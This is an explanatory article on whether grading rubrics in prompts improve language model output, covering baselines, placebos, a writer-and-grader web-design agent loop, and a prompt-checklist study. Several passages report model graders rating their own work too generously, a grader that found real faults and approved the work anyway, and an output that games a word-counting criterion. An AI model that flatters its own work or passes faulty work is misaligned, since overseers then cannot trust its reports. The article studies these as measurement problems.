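# Grading rubrics in prompts: whether stated criteria improve what language models produce

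## What a rubric in a prompt is and how its effect can be measured

A prompt is everything a large language model receives before it begins to write, including the request and any instructions, documents or examples. A rubric is a set of written criteria for judging a piece of work, often with points or weights. Each criterion states one property that the work should have or avoid. Rubrics are marking tools, and developers of language models adopted them to score replies to open-ended requests, such as those for medical advice or an essay, that have no single correct answer to check against. Developers can also put the criteria in the prompt of the model that does the writing, in the hope that the model will try to meet them. Experiments can test whether this improves the writing, but the result depends a good deal on what the experimenter compares the rubric with and who scores the writing.

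The hope that a rubric will improve a model's output comes from classrooms, where many teachers show students the criteria before the work is due. *Using rubrics for formative purposes* (Jonsson, Panadero and colleagues, 2025) cites the team's own 2023 meta-analysis of 21 studies of academic performance, which found an average benefit of 0.45 standard deviations. That would lift an average student above roughly two-thirds of the control group. Jonsson and colleagues then re-examined 15 of the better studies and found effects ranging from below zero to 1.62. In the successful ones, teachers generally explained the rubric, and students drafted, got feedback and revised. In one course the staff only posted a rubric on a discussion board, and the four effects lay between −0.18 and 0.12. Students assessed their own or each other's work in 12 of the 15 studies, and none of the other three was among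 the successes. The evidence from students is therefore mostly about a rubric combined with practice in using it. Pasting criteria into a prompt seems closer to posting them on a discussion board, although a model may need less explanation than a student.

### One request, four prompts

Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey of rubrics for language models, require a rubric to have explicit wording, an organised structure, and criteria that are distinct from one another and that different graders can check with the same result. The instruction "Make it excellent" meets none of these four requirements. The survey also classifies rubrics by granularity. An analytic rubric gives each dimension of quality its own score, while an atomic rubric, commonly called a checklist, consists of items that a grader answers yes or no.

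Context and templates are easy to mistake for criteria. Context is information about the situation, such as the audience, the purpose and the source material. A template is a prescribed form for the output: headings, fields, a length. Take a request to explain reinforcement learning, a way of training a program (the agent) by letting it act in some environment and giving it a reward when things go well. The request could take any of these forms:

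| Prompt | Wording |
|---|---|
| Bare | Explain reinforcement learning. |
| With context | Explain reinforcement learning. The reader runs a hospital's staff rota, cannot program, and is deciding whether to buy scheduling software that uses it. |
| With a template | Explain reinforcement learning in three paragraphs headed "Idea", "Example" and "Limits", 200 words in all. |
| With criteria | Explain reinforcement learning. A good answer proceeds step by step, explains the agent, the environment and the reward, and does not confuse the roles of environment and reward. |

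These categories overlap. The criterion "suits a reader who cannot program" also gives context, and a grader can check a word limit as easily as any other criterion. Real prompts often mix all of these, and when they do, a comparison with the bare request (direct answering, where the model gets only the task) cannot show which ingredient affected the output.

### Scoring, and three uses of the same rubric

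The criteria in the last row are adapted from Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck*. Their version has points: +3 for a complete step-by-step structure, +6 for explaining the key elements, and −7 for confusing the roles of environment and reward. A grader, which may be a model or a person, decides for each criterion whether the output meets it. The rubric score is then

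S = (sum of the points for criteria met) / (sum of the positive points).

The positive points here add up to 9. An answer that meets only the +6 item scores 6/9 = 0.67. An answer that meets all three conditions, including the error, scores (3 + 6 − 7)/9 = 0.22, which is less than the 0.33 for an orderly answer that omits the agent, the environment and the reward. An answer with only the error scores −0.78. Whether this ordering is right depends on how bad the confusion is, which the rubric's writer judges when setting the weights. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) recommends giving factual correctness more weight than clarity of style, and using negative items for errors that are frequent or dangerous.

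Zhou and colleagues use one rubric in three places, and a result about one of them does not automatically hold for the others.

The prompt for the writer, the model that produces the output, lists the criteria under two headings, points to include and points to avoid. The template leaves out the criteria's point values, so the prompt doesn't show how much each criterion counts. It also tells the writer not to mention the criteria. Such a mention could reveal to a grader which answers came from the rubric prompt.

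When a rubric is used in a grader's prompt, a separate model sees the finished answer and a single criterion, and returns an explanation with a verdict of true or false. For a negative item, "true" means the fault is present. There is decent evidence for this use. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) compared five ways of setting up a model as a grader on four benchmarks with expert marks, and the plain single-rubric method reduced error the most, by 9 to 25 percentage points. But this result concerns judging finished answers. Unlike a grader, who can take criteria one at a time, a writer has to satisfy them all in the same text.

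When the rubric score is used as a reward, training adjusts the model to raise that score. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, write it as a weighted sum of the scores on the separate criteria. Because training changes the model itself, a benefit can remain when the prompt contains no rubric.

A rubric in the writer's prompt leaves the model as it was. A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it draws each token from a probability distribution that depends on all the text so far. Write p(output | task) for the probability of a given output when the prompt holds the task alone. With the rubric added, the writer samples from p(output | task, rubric) instead. Nothing in this enforces a criterion. If things go well, outputs that satisfy it become more probable, and the writer can still miss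 it. It also follows that one good answer set beside one poor answer shows very little, since both prompts can yield either. The quantity to estimate is a difference of averages over many tasks and samples:

effect = average Q with the rubric prompt − average Q with the comparison prompt,

where Q is some measure of quality. Most of the difficulty in reading these experiments lies in two choices, the comparison prompt and Q.

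### Four explanations of a gain

If the prompt with the rubric produces better responses, the most obvious reason would be that the criteria supplied missing information about what the user wanted. Criteria differ greatly in how much information they supply. *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (Skalnes, Price and colleagues, 2026) contrasts a criterion that calls for guidance on the dose of acetaminophen for a user weighing 50 kg with one that calls for all relevant clinical facts. The dosage criterion gives the writer part of the answer, while the general one adds almost nothing.

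Models often meet requirements that the prompt leaves out. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) collected 60 plausible requirements for three tasks (explaining code, giving travel advice and describing products) and wrote prompts that each stated half of the requirements for the task. Leaving a requirement out lowered the rate at which outputs met it by 22.6% on average, but in 41.1% of cases the models still met an unstated requirement more than 98% of the time. They did so more often for format requirements (70.7%) than for conditional ones (22.9%), such as a weather warning needed only on some trips. The models tested, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and o3-mini, are all well behind current ones, and the strongest of the three guessed the most requirements. Stating routine criteria therefore probably adds less information today, while unusual, situation-specific criteria probably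 keep more of their value.

An experimenter can test this explanation by putting the same facts into the prompt as ordinary context, without a list of criteria. If the rubric helps because of the information it contains, the context should help about as much. The experimenter can also try a mismatched rubric, meaning one written for a different question. It has the form of a rubric but lacks the relevant content, so the gain should vanish if the explanation is right.

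A rubric might instead work by moving the model off its default style. After a model's main training, developers tune it to answer as an assistant, and Yang and colleagues suspect that this is why models meet so many formatting requirements unasked. The same tuning could make the most probable answer rather generic even when the model is capable of something better. If so, almost any firm instruction to depart from the default would help. To test this, one can compare the rubric with a prompt that tells the model to avoid its usual style without saying what to do instead. If that prompt raises quality as much as the rubric does, the content of the criteria had little to do with the improvement. The test cannot fully separate the two effects, because a criterion such as "uses no bullet points" both tells the model what is wanted and moves it off its default.

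Criteria could also prompt planning and checking. Many models write out reasoning before they answer, and they can use a list of criteria first to plan and then to test the draft. The classroom results are consistent with this explanation, since most of the successes involved revision. An experiment to test it needs four conditions: criteria or no criteria, each with and without an instruction to plan, draft and check. If the instruction alone produces the same gain, the rubric is unnecessary. If the criteria help only when the model has room to reason first, they probably work through checking. If they help equally in both cases, that is evidence against this explanation.

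Any longer or more demanding prompt might improve the output as much as a rubric does. Models react to small and irrelevant changes in wording, as Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) show in *Compared to What?*. When they swapped the patient's gender in 919 clinical cases from a set of medical exam questions, the model changed its answer in 14.9% of them. Paraphrasing a sentence changed 14.1%, so the first figure alone is little evidence of sensitivity to gender. They then revisited a benchmark on which earlier researchers had reported effects of patients' gender and of writing style. Only 5 of 120 tests reached significance when the effects were measured against a paraphrase that altered a similar share of the text. The study didn't test rubrics, and a changed answer is not necessarily a better one, but the same logic applies. To show that a rubric's criteria matter, it has to improve the output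 more than a placebo of similar size does.

Researchers on other topics have built such placebos. *Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies* (2026) describes one for rating how persuasive an argument is. The control prompt restates the plain prompt at greater length than the average prompt with strategy guidance, and it comes in six wordings so that the result doesn't depend on a single phrasing. *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) compares a reminder about a specific reasoning error with a control reminder of about the same length that only asks for a clear, properly formatted choice with a brief explanation. The control had smaller or inconsistent effects, though the researchers measured these on activity inside the model and not on the quality of its answers.

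A placebo for a rubric should match its length and also its signal that someone will judge the work. A neutral filler paragraph demands nothing, so a second control could ask for thorough work to a high professional standard without naming any criteria. All four explanations may be partly true of the same gain, and an experiment that compares only a bare prompt with a rubric prompt can't show how much each contributes.

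### Three recurring measurement problems

Comparing a rubric with a one-line request such as "Explain reinforcement learning" can make the rubric look more effective than it is. Few people who care about the result would send only that; they would at least mention who is going to read it. If the comparison prompt leaves this out, the rubric gets credit for improvements that mentioning the reader would have produced. A fairer baseline is the prompt that a competent user would write without a rubric. Testing one wording of that prompt may not be enough, because Yang, Shi and colleagues found that success on unstated requirements varied from prompt to prompt more than twice as much as success on stated ones. A single baseline can therefore score unusually high or low by chance.

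Next, suppose that the writer sees three criteria and the grader computes S from the same three. A higher score then shows that the writer can follow instructions, which is useful to know and is enough if the criteria cover everything the user wants. Usually they cover only part of it, and a writer can satisfy them while neglecting the rest. Zhou and colleagues give a crude example, a request for a one-sentence restaurant review that uses the word "delicious" at least five times. A rule that counts the word will pass an answer consisting of little else. Better criteria make this harder, but S still does not measure the qualities they leave out. To measure those, the experimenter needs a test that does not use the criteria shown to the writer, such as a known correct answer, a rubric by a different expert, or readers who choose between outputs without knowing which prompt produced them. Results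 on S and on an independent test can differ greatly. When Skalnes and colleagues had a model edit medical answers to pass every item of one rubric, the answers gained at most 11% of the criteria they had been failing on a separate expert rubric.

Independent graders may reward length or polish. Rubric prompts tend to produce longer and more orderly answers, because writers add passages to address each criterion. A grader who mistakes length for thoroughness, or neat headings for clear thought, will then report a gain even if the substance is no better. Model graders may also favour machine-written text in general. The scoring formula can favour length too, since if every item rewards the presence of something, extra material can raise S but never lower it. Negative items for errors and padding correct some of this, if the rubric includes them. An experimenter can also report the length of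 the outputs alongside their scores, or hold length fixed. However, if a rubric leads the writer to add a needed warning, the answer gets longer for a good reason, and a strict word limit would hide that part of the gain.

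## Four design criteria given to a web-design agent

It is hard to test a rubric on web design, because there is no correct answer to check a page against and much of the quality is a matter of taste. In *Harness design for long-running application development* (March 2026), Prithvi Rajasekaran of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, described an attempt to write that taste down. He reported that Claude tends to produce safe, predictable layouts that work but look unremarkable. He wrote four criteria and put them in the prompts of two agents, meaning models that use tools and work through many steps unaided. One agent, the writer, built the page, and a separate grader evaluated it.

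| Criterion | What a good page has | Claude's usual level |
|---|---|---|
| Design quality | Colours, type, layout and images that form a coherent whole with its own mood | Often bland |
| Originality | Signs of deliberate choices, in place of templates and library defaults | Often bland |
| Craft | Sound spacing, contrast, colour harmony and hierarchy of type | Already good |
| Functionality | Users can find the main actions and finish tasks without guessing | Already good |

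Rajasekaran gave design quality and originality more weight than craft and functionality because Claude already did well on the last two. Suppose a conventional page scores 4 on design quality and originality and 9 on craft and functionality, while a bolder page scores 7 on the first pair and 6 on the second. With equal weights, both average 6.5. If the first pair counts double, the conventional page drops to 5.7 and the bolder one rises to 6.7, so the weighting favors a riskier design even if it is somewhat less tidy.

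The originality criterion also failed designs for using unmodified stock components or for showing signs of machine-made design, which Rajasekaran calls "AI slop", such as purple gradients over white cards. This part is much more concrete than the rest, so graders would rarely disagree about whether a page has a purple gradient, though they could easily disagree about whether it has a distinct mood.

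### The loop, and why the writer did not grade itself

The writer produced a page in ordinary web code. The grader opened it in a browser through Playwright, a tool that lets a program click, scroll and take screenshots. After trying the page out, the grader scored each criterion and wrote a critique. *Code Aesthetics with Agentic Reward Feedback* (2025) gives a reason for this step, arguing that scoring from static screenshots overemphasises looks and neglects usability. The critique went back to the writer, which decided whether to refine its design or, if the scores were not improving, start again in a different style. A run had 5 to 15 rounds and could take four hours.

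Scores generally rose and then levelled off. The pages also became more complicated, and Rajasekaran regularly preferred a page from the middle of a run to the final one. His most striking example is a site for a Dutch art museum. After nine rounds the writer had produced a polished dark landing page, much as he had expected. In the tenth it discarded that page and built a three-dimensional room with a checkered floor, pictures on the walls and doorways to other galleries.

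He used a separate grader because agents asked to assess their own work tend to praise it confidently, even when a person can see that it is mediocre. This did not remove the leniency, because the grader was also a language model and inclined to be generous to model-written work. But he found it much easier to make a separate grader sceptical than to make an agent critical of its own work. He made the grader more sceptical partly by giving it sample pages with detailed scores that matched his own preferences.

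Other researchers have measured the bias that remains when a model grades its own finished work. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) compares how often a model wrongly marks a failed criterion as met in its own answers and in those of unrelated models. On programming problems, where unit tests showed whether the criteria were met, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made this mistake 1.8 times as often with its own code. On a benchmark of simple writing instructions the ratio was 0.98, which means no favouritism. The bias therefore varies a lot by task, and none of the tasks was visual design. *Composition, Not Conversation* (2026) reports a smaller but more uniform effect in models that answer questions about images. After the researchers corrected for how good each model was and how lenient each grader was, all eleven models favoured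 themselves, by 2.6 points out of 100 on average.

The loop can still work despite such a bias. In *GAUGE* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 favored Claude agents over others by 0.75 points on a seven-point scale, relative to a grader from OpenAI, but the ranking of the agents held up. If the inflation is about the same for all of Claude's pages, the grader can still tell a better round from a worse one. Inflation does more harm when a page only has to reach a fixed score.

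The nearest controlled test of such a loop is *Vision-Guided Iterative Refinement for Frontend Code Generation*, by Sansford, Law and colleagues at Amazon (2026). They ran 600 real requests for web pages through three rounds of critique and revision. Claude Sonnet 4.5's average score rose from 7.58 to 8.05 out of 10, with about four-fifths of the gain coming in the first round. Three rounds used about 20 times as many tokens as a single draft. With a much smaller model, one round of critique raised scores by 6.2%, compared with 1.5% when the researchers simply asked it to refine its code, so the critique does seem to matter, at least for a weak model. The scoring model agreed with human votes on 69.5% of 200 pairs of pages, which is decent, but the half-point gain could still mean less than it appears to. The experiment also doesn't test the effect of putting criteria in the prompt, because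 the model writing the pages never saw the scoring criteria.

### Effects of the criteria before any feedback

Rajasekaran made two observations about the criteria that bear more directly on rubrics in prompts than the loop's later results do. The first is that pages from the initial round, made before the grader gave any feedback, were already noticeably better than pages made "with no prompting at all". He concludes that the criteria and the language around them steered Claude away from its generic defaults.

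That is plausible, but the baseline is very weak. The criteria contain a good deal of design advice, which could also be given as plain instructions. Anthropic already distributes such instructions for Claude in *Frontend Design*, an add-on for its coding tool. They include choosing unexpected font pairings and asymmetric layouts, and avoiding generic fonts, purple gradients and cookie-cutter components. Rajasekaran had worked on an add-on of this kind with colleagues, and says it raised Claude's designs well above the baseline before progress stalled. A more informative test would have compared first-round pages made with such instructions to first-round pages made with the criteria. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether wording the advice as criteria added anything or whether the advice alone explains the improvement. The writer's prompt also included instructions for what to do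 after each evaluation. These implied that the work would be judged, which could have had an effect of its own.

The second observation is that including phrases like "the best designs are museum quality" pushed the pages toward a particular shared look. The phrase had this effect even though it is nearly useless as a criterion, since it names no property that a grader could check. A likely reason is that a model doesn't separate the standard a phrase sets from the phrase's associations. A person takes "museum quality" to mean "very good", but the words may also make a model more likely to produce gallery-like pages. If so, all praise in a rubric also acts as a small style instruction, even when the rubric's author didn't intend one.

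The grader sees one page at a time and judges whether it shows deliberate choices, so a hundred pages could each meet the originality criterion and still look alike. Banning purple gradients removes one default, but the model may replace it with the same alternative every time.

There is good evidence that models repeat themselves in this way. In *Mine, Sample, Render*, Triaridis, Sharp and Jojic (2026) had GPT-5.5 generate ten web pages for each of 100 prompts. They measured variety with the Vendi Score, which is roughly the number of effectively different items in a set, so ten pages would score between 1 if they were identical and close to 10 if they were unrelated. Screenshots of the GPT-5.5 pages averaged 2.4. The researchers argue that every prompt leaves some choices open, that models keep making those choices in the same way, and that asking for diversity does not tell the model what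 to vary. They extracted several hundred design attributes from existing pages and added a different combination to the prompt for each new page, which raised the score to 4.1. A fixed rubric, by contrast, adds the same words to every prompt.

Whether convergence is bad depends on who wants the pages. *Generative UI* (2026) produced it on purpose by replacing a short style section in the prompt with a detailed one that specified colours and fonts. The pages all took on the chosen style, including the icons and generated images, as a company with a house style would want. In *Interrogating Design Homogenization in Web Vibe Coding*, Shin, Lee and Gao (2026) worry about the wider effect if many people without design training make their sites by prompting and accept what comes out. Their paper analyses risks without measuring them, but the worry would apply to a popular rubric as much as to a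 model's defaults.

### Criteria agreed before each stage of an application

Rajasekaran then extended the method to whole applications. A third agent, the planner, expanded a request of one to four sentences into a specification, and the writer built it one feature at a time, in stages called sprints. He kept the specification general because a wrong technical detail would have spread through everything built on it. As a result, requirements such as "the game has a level editor" were too general for a grader to test.

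The agents filled the gap with what he calls a sprint contract. Before writing any code for a stage, the writer proposed what it would build and how to verify it. The grader reviewed the proposal, and the two went back and forth until they agreed. The writer therefore helped set its own rubric, but the grader could object if the tests were too easy or missed the point. The contracts were detailed, and the one for the level editor had 27 criteria, which is a lot for a writer to keep track of.

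The grader then used the running application and marked it on product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. Each of these had a hard threshold, and a score below any one of them failed the whole stage. Under the weighted scheme, by contrast, a beautiful page can make up for a clumsy menu. Thresholds make sense when one broken part ruins the product, but they depend on how severe the grader is in absolute terms, so leniency does the most damage here. In early runs the grader would find a real fault, conclude that it was minor and approve the work. Rajasekaran had to read its logs, find the verdicts he disagreed with and revise its prompt several times before he considered the marking reasonable, and some bugs still got through after that.

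In one comparison, he asked for a program for making retro video games. A single agent using Claude Opus 4.5 produced something that looked right, but the game's characters did not respond to the controls. The full system's version was playable, with some rough edges, and cost over 20 times as much. The full system also had a planner, a 16-feature specification, access to the design skill and far more computation, so this result can't be credited to the criteria.

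With the next model, Opus 4.6, Rajasekaran dropped the stages and their contracts and had the grader check the application only at the end. The writer could now handle many tasks that had previously needed checking, and the grader was unnecessary overhead for those. It still helped on harder parts. When the system built a browser-based music production program, the grader found that users could not drag clips along the timeline and that the record button did not capture sound. Rajasekaran recommends using a grader when the task is beyond what the current model does reliably alone.

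He put less weight on craft and functionality by the same logic, because Claude already did both well. If that generalises, a rubric needs revising with each new model, as criteria that once helped gradually become unnecessary. Anthropic has since released stronger models, so the exact boundary he found is already out of date.

### How far to trust the result

Nearly all of this rests on one engineer's impressions. Rajasekaran knew which pages came from which setup, gives no count of runs and reports no ratings by anyone else. The grader's scores are not independent support, because he tuned the grader until it agreed with him. Rising scores show that the pages better matched a grader tuned to his taste. That may be what he wanted, but other people might not prefer the results.

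By Anthropic's own standards, this falls short of an evaluation. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends running several trials per task because outputs vary between runs, calibrating model graders against human experts, and using human studies where quality is subjective. It also says that 20 to 50 tasks are enough to start with when effects are large, so a basic test of the four criteria could have been fairly small. However, the web-design article is an account of engineering work and is not presented as a controlled study.

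Other studies have used independent ratings of designs. For the UI-Bench benchmark, Jung, Garcinuno and Mateega (2025) collected more than 4,000 expert judgments on pairs of sites, drawn from 300 sites generated by ten tools. *FigmaEval* (2026) scores designs against 22 rubrics and separately records which design human reviewers prefer, so that one measure can be checked against the other. Either method would work for comparing criteria with plain design advice.

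One independent replication exists, but it covers only the programming half. A GitHub user, ridermw, ran five coding tasks with Claude Sonnet 4, once with a single agent and once with a planner, a writer and a grader. The three-agent system passed four tasks and the single agent passed three. The three-agent system's first-round work scored lower than the single agent's on three tasks, the same on one and higher on one, so ridermw lists the first-round advantage as not confirmed. This is weak evidence against Rajasekaran's observation, because the grading was erratic (in one case functionality got 8 out of 10 although half the tests failed) and the planner's specification also affected the first round. ridermw did not vary the wording of the criteria.

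### Anthropic's later guidance on rubrics

Anthropic turned the pattern into a product feature called outcomes. A developer supplies a rubric, a separate grader checks the work against it, and the agent revises until it passes or runs out of attempts. *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) reports that agents' success rate rose by up to 10 points over an ordinary prompting loop, with the largest gains on the hardest tasks. It says the feature also suits subjective work such as following visual guidelines. It reports gains of 8.4% for Word documents and 10.1% for slides on internal benchmarks of file generation. These gains reflect the combined effect of the rubric, the grader and the extra attempts.

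The accompanying advice in Anthropic's *Define outcomes* recommends stricter wording than Rajasekaran used. It recommends explicit items, such as a price column that contains numbers, and warns that vague ones make grading noisy. It also suggests showing Claude a good example and turning its analysis into a rubric. LangChain, which makes tools for building agents, added a similar feature in June 2026. Seshadri and Runkle (2026) say in *Introducing Rubrics* that it works best when success is clear and verifiable. Rajasekaran's phrase "a distinct mood and identity" would not meet that description. Rajasekaran's experience suggests that loose criteria, even if they make poor tests, can still be useful in a writer's prompt, where they only have to shift the style.

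Nowicki and Bhat (2026), in *Outcomes*, a guide on Anthropic's developer site, discuss whether to put the rubric in the writer's prompt. They say that doing so "helps the writer aim better", though they don't measure this effect, and that the writer would still be grading its own work and would not go back to recheck a source. In their worked example, the writer gets a list of seven topics for a brief on electric-car charging, and only the grader gets the rubric that defines adequate coverage. The first draft failed on two topics because it described certain electricity charges without giving a figure and cited a news article for a company's losses where the rubric required the company's official annual or quarterly report. The writer couldn't have known about either requirement and needed two revisions to meet them. A writer that had seen the rubric at the start might have needed none.

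## A prompt-writing checklist compared with bare requests

The writer in Nowicki and Bhat's example failed on two requirements because its prompt didn't contain them. A user can supply such details without a rubric by writing a fuller request. In *Less Back-and-Forth*, Ghosh and two colleagues (2026) measured how much this helps. They gave ChatGPT, Claude and Grok everyday tasks in three versions: a bare request, a request rewritten using a checklist, and a request that told the model to ask a few questions before starting. On a scale from 0 to 8, the bare requests averaged 5.67, the checklist versions 7.50 and the versions with questions 6.67.

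Ghosh's checklist is a kind of rubric, but it was a guide for the person writing the prompt, and the models never saw it. The study mostly measures what context and a template add to a very short request, so it shouldn't count as evidence for putting rubrics in prompts.

### What the checklist added

In the three-part checklist, the user states the model's role or the limits it should follow (roles and rules), who the output is for and why they need it (context), and the layout (answer format). The bare planning request was "Plan a vacation in Europe." The checklist version asked for seven days for two adults on about $2,500, with art, walkable cities, vegetarian food and no driving, written as a day-by-day itinerary with a rough budget. None of the prompts Ghosh prints assigns the model a role, so in practice the first part contained only rules.

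The scorers used a separate rubric, with up to 2 points each for task completion, correctness, compliance with the stated requirements, and clarity. No prompt mentioned these four criteria. A few of the rules, such as the demand for "clean, runnable code", are criteria in the broad sense, and they may have helped. But they were tested together with the context and the template, and Ghosh leaves testing the parts separately to future work.

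| Mean score out of 8 | Bare | Questions first | Checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 5.62 | 7.12 | 7.88 |
| Claude | 6.00 | 7.38 | 7.25 |
| Grok | 5.38 | 5.50 | 7.38 |
| Summarising | 6.00 | 7.67 | 7.67 |
| Explaining | 6.50 | 7.00 | 7.33 |
| Planning | 5.50 | 6.50 | 7.17 |
| Coding | 4.67 | 5.50 | 7.83 |

Ghosh lists all 72 trials, and the averages match them. Each condition has 24 trials, or eight per model, apparently from running two tasks of each type once. These samples are too small to support fine distinctions. Claude's better result with questions, for example, is a difference of one point over eight trials (59 against 58).

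The main result is probably not due to chance, though. The checklist version beat the bare one in 20 of the 24 pairs, lost in three and tied in one. With the eight tasks as the sample, the 95% confidence interval for the gain is roughly 0.7 to 3.0 points. The bare request did better on only one task, the second explanation, by 7.67 to 6.67. That request was only about five tokens long, so it presumably named a topic the models already knew how to explain. The checklist gained 2.67 points on the other explanation task, so the modest average for explaining combines two very different results.

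Ghosh also reports that the checklist saved effort. Checklist trials averaged 683 tokens of input and output combined, against 962 for bare requests, but two-thirds of that difference comes from a single trial in which Grok answered the bare coding request with 4,676 tokens. The operators also didn't follow up on weak answers as a real user would, so both kinds of prompt took one turn and the study could not show a reduction in turns.

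### Why the bare requests scored so low

The largest gain was in coding, but the two coding prompts ask for different things. The bare prompt is "Generate code for user input." The checklist version asks for a Python program that checks whether a string is a palindrome (reads the same backwards), ignoring spaces and capitals. A model given only the bare prompt has no way to know that the program should check for palindromes. Ghosh describes the underlying task as the same in every condition, which seems inconsistent with these prompts. The Europe request has a milder version of the problem, since a traveller who ate no meat and couldn't drive would normally say so.

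The compliance score adds to the difficulty because it depends on how many constraints a prompt states. "Plan a vacation in Europe" states almost none. A scorer could give the answer 2 points because it broke no rule, or 0 because it ignored preferences that the scorer had in mind. That 2-point difference is larger than the 1.83-point gap between the bare and checklist prompts. Ghosh publishes only the total for each trial, so readers can't tell how the scorers handled this. The complaint that bare outputs were often "misaligned with the desired format" suggests that they deducted points for unstated preferences, since the bare prompts didn't state a format.

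In *Evaluating 5W3H Structured Prompting for Intent Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, Peng (2026) compared one-line requests with prompts that also specified details such as purpose, audience, method and tone, and found the opposite distortion. The one-line requests got inflated marks for keeping to constraints because they contained so few. Peng added a score for how well the output served the user's likely purpose, and had a model assign it without knowing which prompt had produced the output. On this score, the fuller prompts led by 4.61 to 4.34 out of 5. They scored 0.9 standard deviations higher on business analysis but 0.5 lower on travel planning, where Ghosh's checklist had seemed to help. Peng's company makes the tool behind the fuller prompts, which is a reason for some caution about the overall gain, but less about the loss.

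Ghosh's scorers had also run the prompts, so they knew which condition they were judging, and the study's first hypothesis was that the checklist would produce better results. Ghosh acknowledges the lack of blind raters. A different person ran and scored each system (Gabriella Polach for ChatGPT, Abdou Sow for Claude, Ghosh for Grok), so an apparent difference between models could be a difference between scorers.

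The marking may have been lenient. The printed checklist prompt for summaries limits them to 100 words, or usually 130 to 150 tokens. The log lists Claude's two checklist summaries at 629 and 311 tokens, and both scored 8 out of 8. Perhaps the counts include something besides the summary, or the second task had a different limit. Otherwise, at least one answer broke an explicit rule and still got full marks for compliance.

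### Eight prompts that would separate the parts

Other studies combine the parts differently. *Context-Augmented Code Generation* (2026) attributes a 49% improvement in a coding agent's "decision compliance" to product context in its full title. But the setup with context also included writing a specification with explicit acceptance criteria before coding began, and the researchers say the improvement can't be attributed to context alone. Readers might therefore credit context with gains that may have come from the criteria, whereas Ghosh's result could lead them to make the opposite mistake.

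To find out what criteria add, an experimenter has to switch context, template and criteria on and off independently. For the Europe request, the three parts might look like this:

| Part | Text added to "Plan a vacation in Europe" |
|---|---|
| Context | We are two adults with about $2,500 to spend. We like art, eat vegetarian food and don't drive. |
| Template | Use one heading per day and end with a budget table. |
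| Criteria | A good plan leaves enough time to get between stops, gives prices that add up to its total, and says what to book ahead. |

Two settings for each of three parts give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 prompts: the bare request, three with one part, three with two parts, and one with everything. Write Q for average quality, with letters for the parts present (C for context, T for template, R for the rubric's criteria) and Q(0) for the bare request. Ghosh's study estimates something close to Q(CT) − Q(0). The average effect of the criteria is

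[Q(R) − Q(0) + Q(CR) − Q(C) + Q(TR) − Q(T) + Q(CTR) − Q(CT)] / 4.

For someone who already writes decent prompts, the most useful number is the last difference, Q(CTR) − Q(CT). If the bare request scores 5.0, criteria alone raise it to 6.5, context and template together reach 7.2, and all three reach 7.3, then comparing only the first two prompts would show a gain of 1.5 points from the criteria. This user, whose prompts already include context and a template, would gain 0.1.

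The experimenter needs all eight prompts because the effects may not add up. Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues (2026), in *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation*, varied the output format, the role assigned to the model and the urgency of the request, with three settings of each. They ran all 27 combinations on 164 programming problems and scored the code with hidden tests. GPT-4o-mini solved 73.8% of the problems with the plain prompt. JSON output (a structured data format), an expert role and a moderate appeal to importance each appeared to help when tested alone. Adding up their separate effects predicted 85.4% for the combination, but the model solved only 73.2%, about the same as with the plain prompt. The two GPT-4.1 models showed no such shortfall on average, so this may be less of a problem with newer models, but the experimenter can't know without running the combinations.

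Each further split of the criteria, for instance into those about facts and those about style, doubles the number of prompts to test. Some designs require fewer prompts. *TCARD* (2026) screens 15 prompt components by including three at a time, and tests 21 of the 455 possible combinations on 200 maths problems each.

Prompts with more parts are also longer, a confound that Jadhav and colleagues acknowledge in their data. Neutral filler can even out the length, but Yang and colleagues used a neater method in their study of unstated requirements. Each of their main prompts stated ten consecutive items from a list of 20, moving along the list from prompt to prompt. Each requirement therefore appeared in only some of the prompts, while the number of requirements stayed the same.

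Scorers should see the outputs in random order, without the prompts. They should judge all eight conditions by what this couple wants, whether or not the prompt mentioned it. This rightly favours the prompts with context, but it doesn't bias the comparison between prompts with and without criteria. As an independent measure, travellers could choose between two plans, or someone could check whether the museums are open on the proposed days.

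The sample would have to be larger than Ghosh's, in which the gain from the checklist had a standard deviation of about 1.8 points across trials. If the gain from criteria varies as much, comparing one prompt with criteria and one without would take about 100 tasks for an 80% chance of detecting an average gain of half a point. The full design yields four such comparisons per task, so somewhat fewer tasks might be enough. Generating 800 outputs is cheap, and the main cost would be the blind scoring.

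### Studies that vary some of the parts

No study discussed here applies that design to a piece of writing, but several separate at least two parts of a prompt. The most thorough, *Much Ado about Prompting* (Çelebi and Penczynski, 2026), made about 703,000 requests to four models, asking them to classify messages that people had sent during economics experiments. The researchers used the instructions prepared for human coders as prompts and separately varied the category definitions, the description of the experiment, the underlying theory and the worked examples. Of these, the definitions are closest to criteria.

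Accuracy here means agreement with labels that two human coders had independently agreed on. Given only one-line definitions, GPT 5.4 was right 47.4% of the time when judging how many steps ahead a player in a voting game was thinking. With the full definitions, description and theory, it was right 81.3% of the time. On a second task of the same kind, accuracy rose from 49.6% to 81.0%. But on a task that asked whether a message contained a promise, it rose only from 73.2% to 74.2%, which is within random variation. Çelebi and Penczynski attribute the difference to the fact that the model can already recognize a promise, whereas the theory of strategic thinking is technical and rare in its training data. That fits the idea that criteria help by supplying missing information.

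Context and definitions partly substituted for each other. When the voting-game prompt had only a one-line definition, adding the theory section helped a good deal, and adding the description of the experiment helped when the theory was also included. With the full definitions in the prompt, adding either made little difference to the two larger models. If rubrics for writing work the same way, they will look most useful when compared with prompts that lack context.

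Presentation mattered much less. With the full instructions, changing the layout had almost no reliable effect on any model, and assigning a role on its own never had a reliable effect. In the study by Jadhav and colleagues, assigning a role also changed the average by less than 2 percentage points in all four standard models. The role is therefore probably the least useful part of Ghosh's checklist. Lengthening the prompt did not help GPT 5.4 in this setting either. Its accuracy did not change when Çelebi and Penczynski added more elaborate instructions or irrelevant text of the same length.

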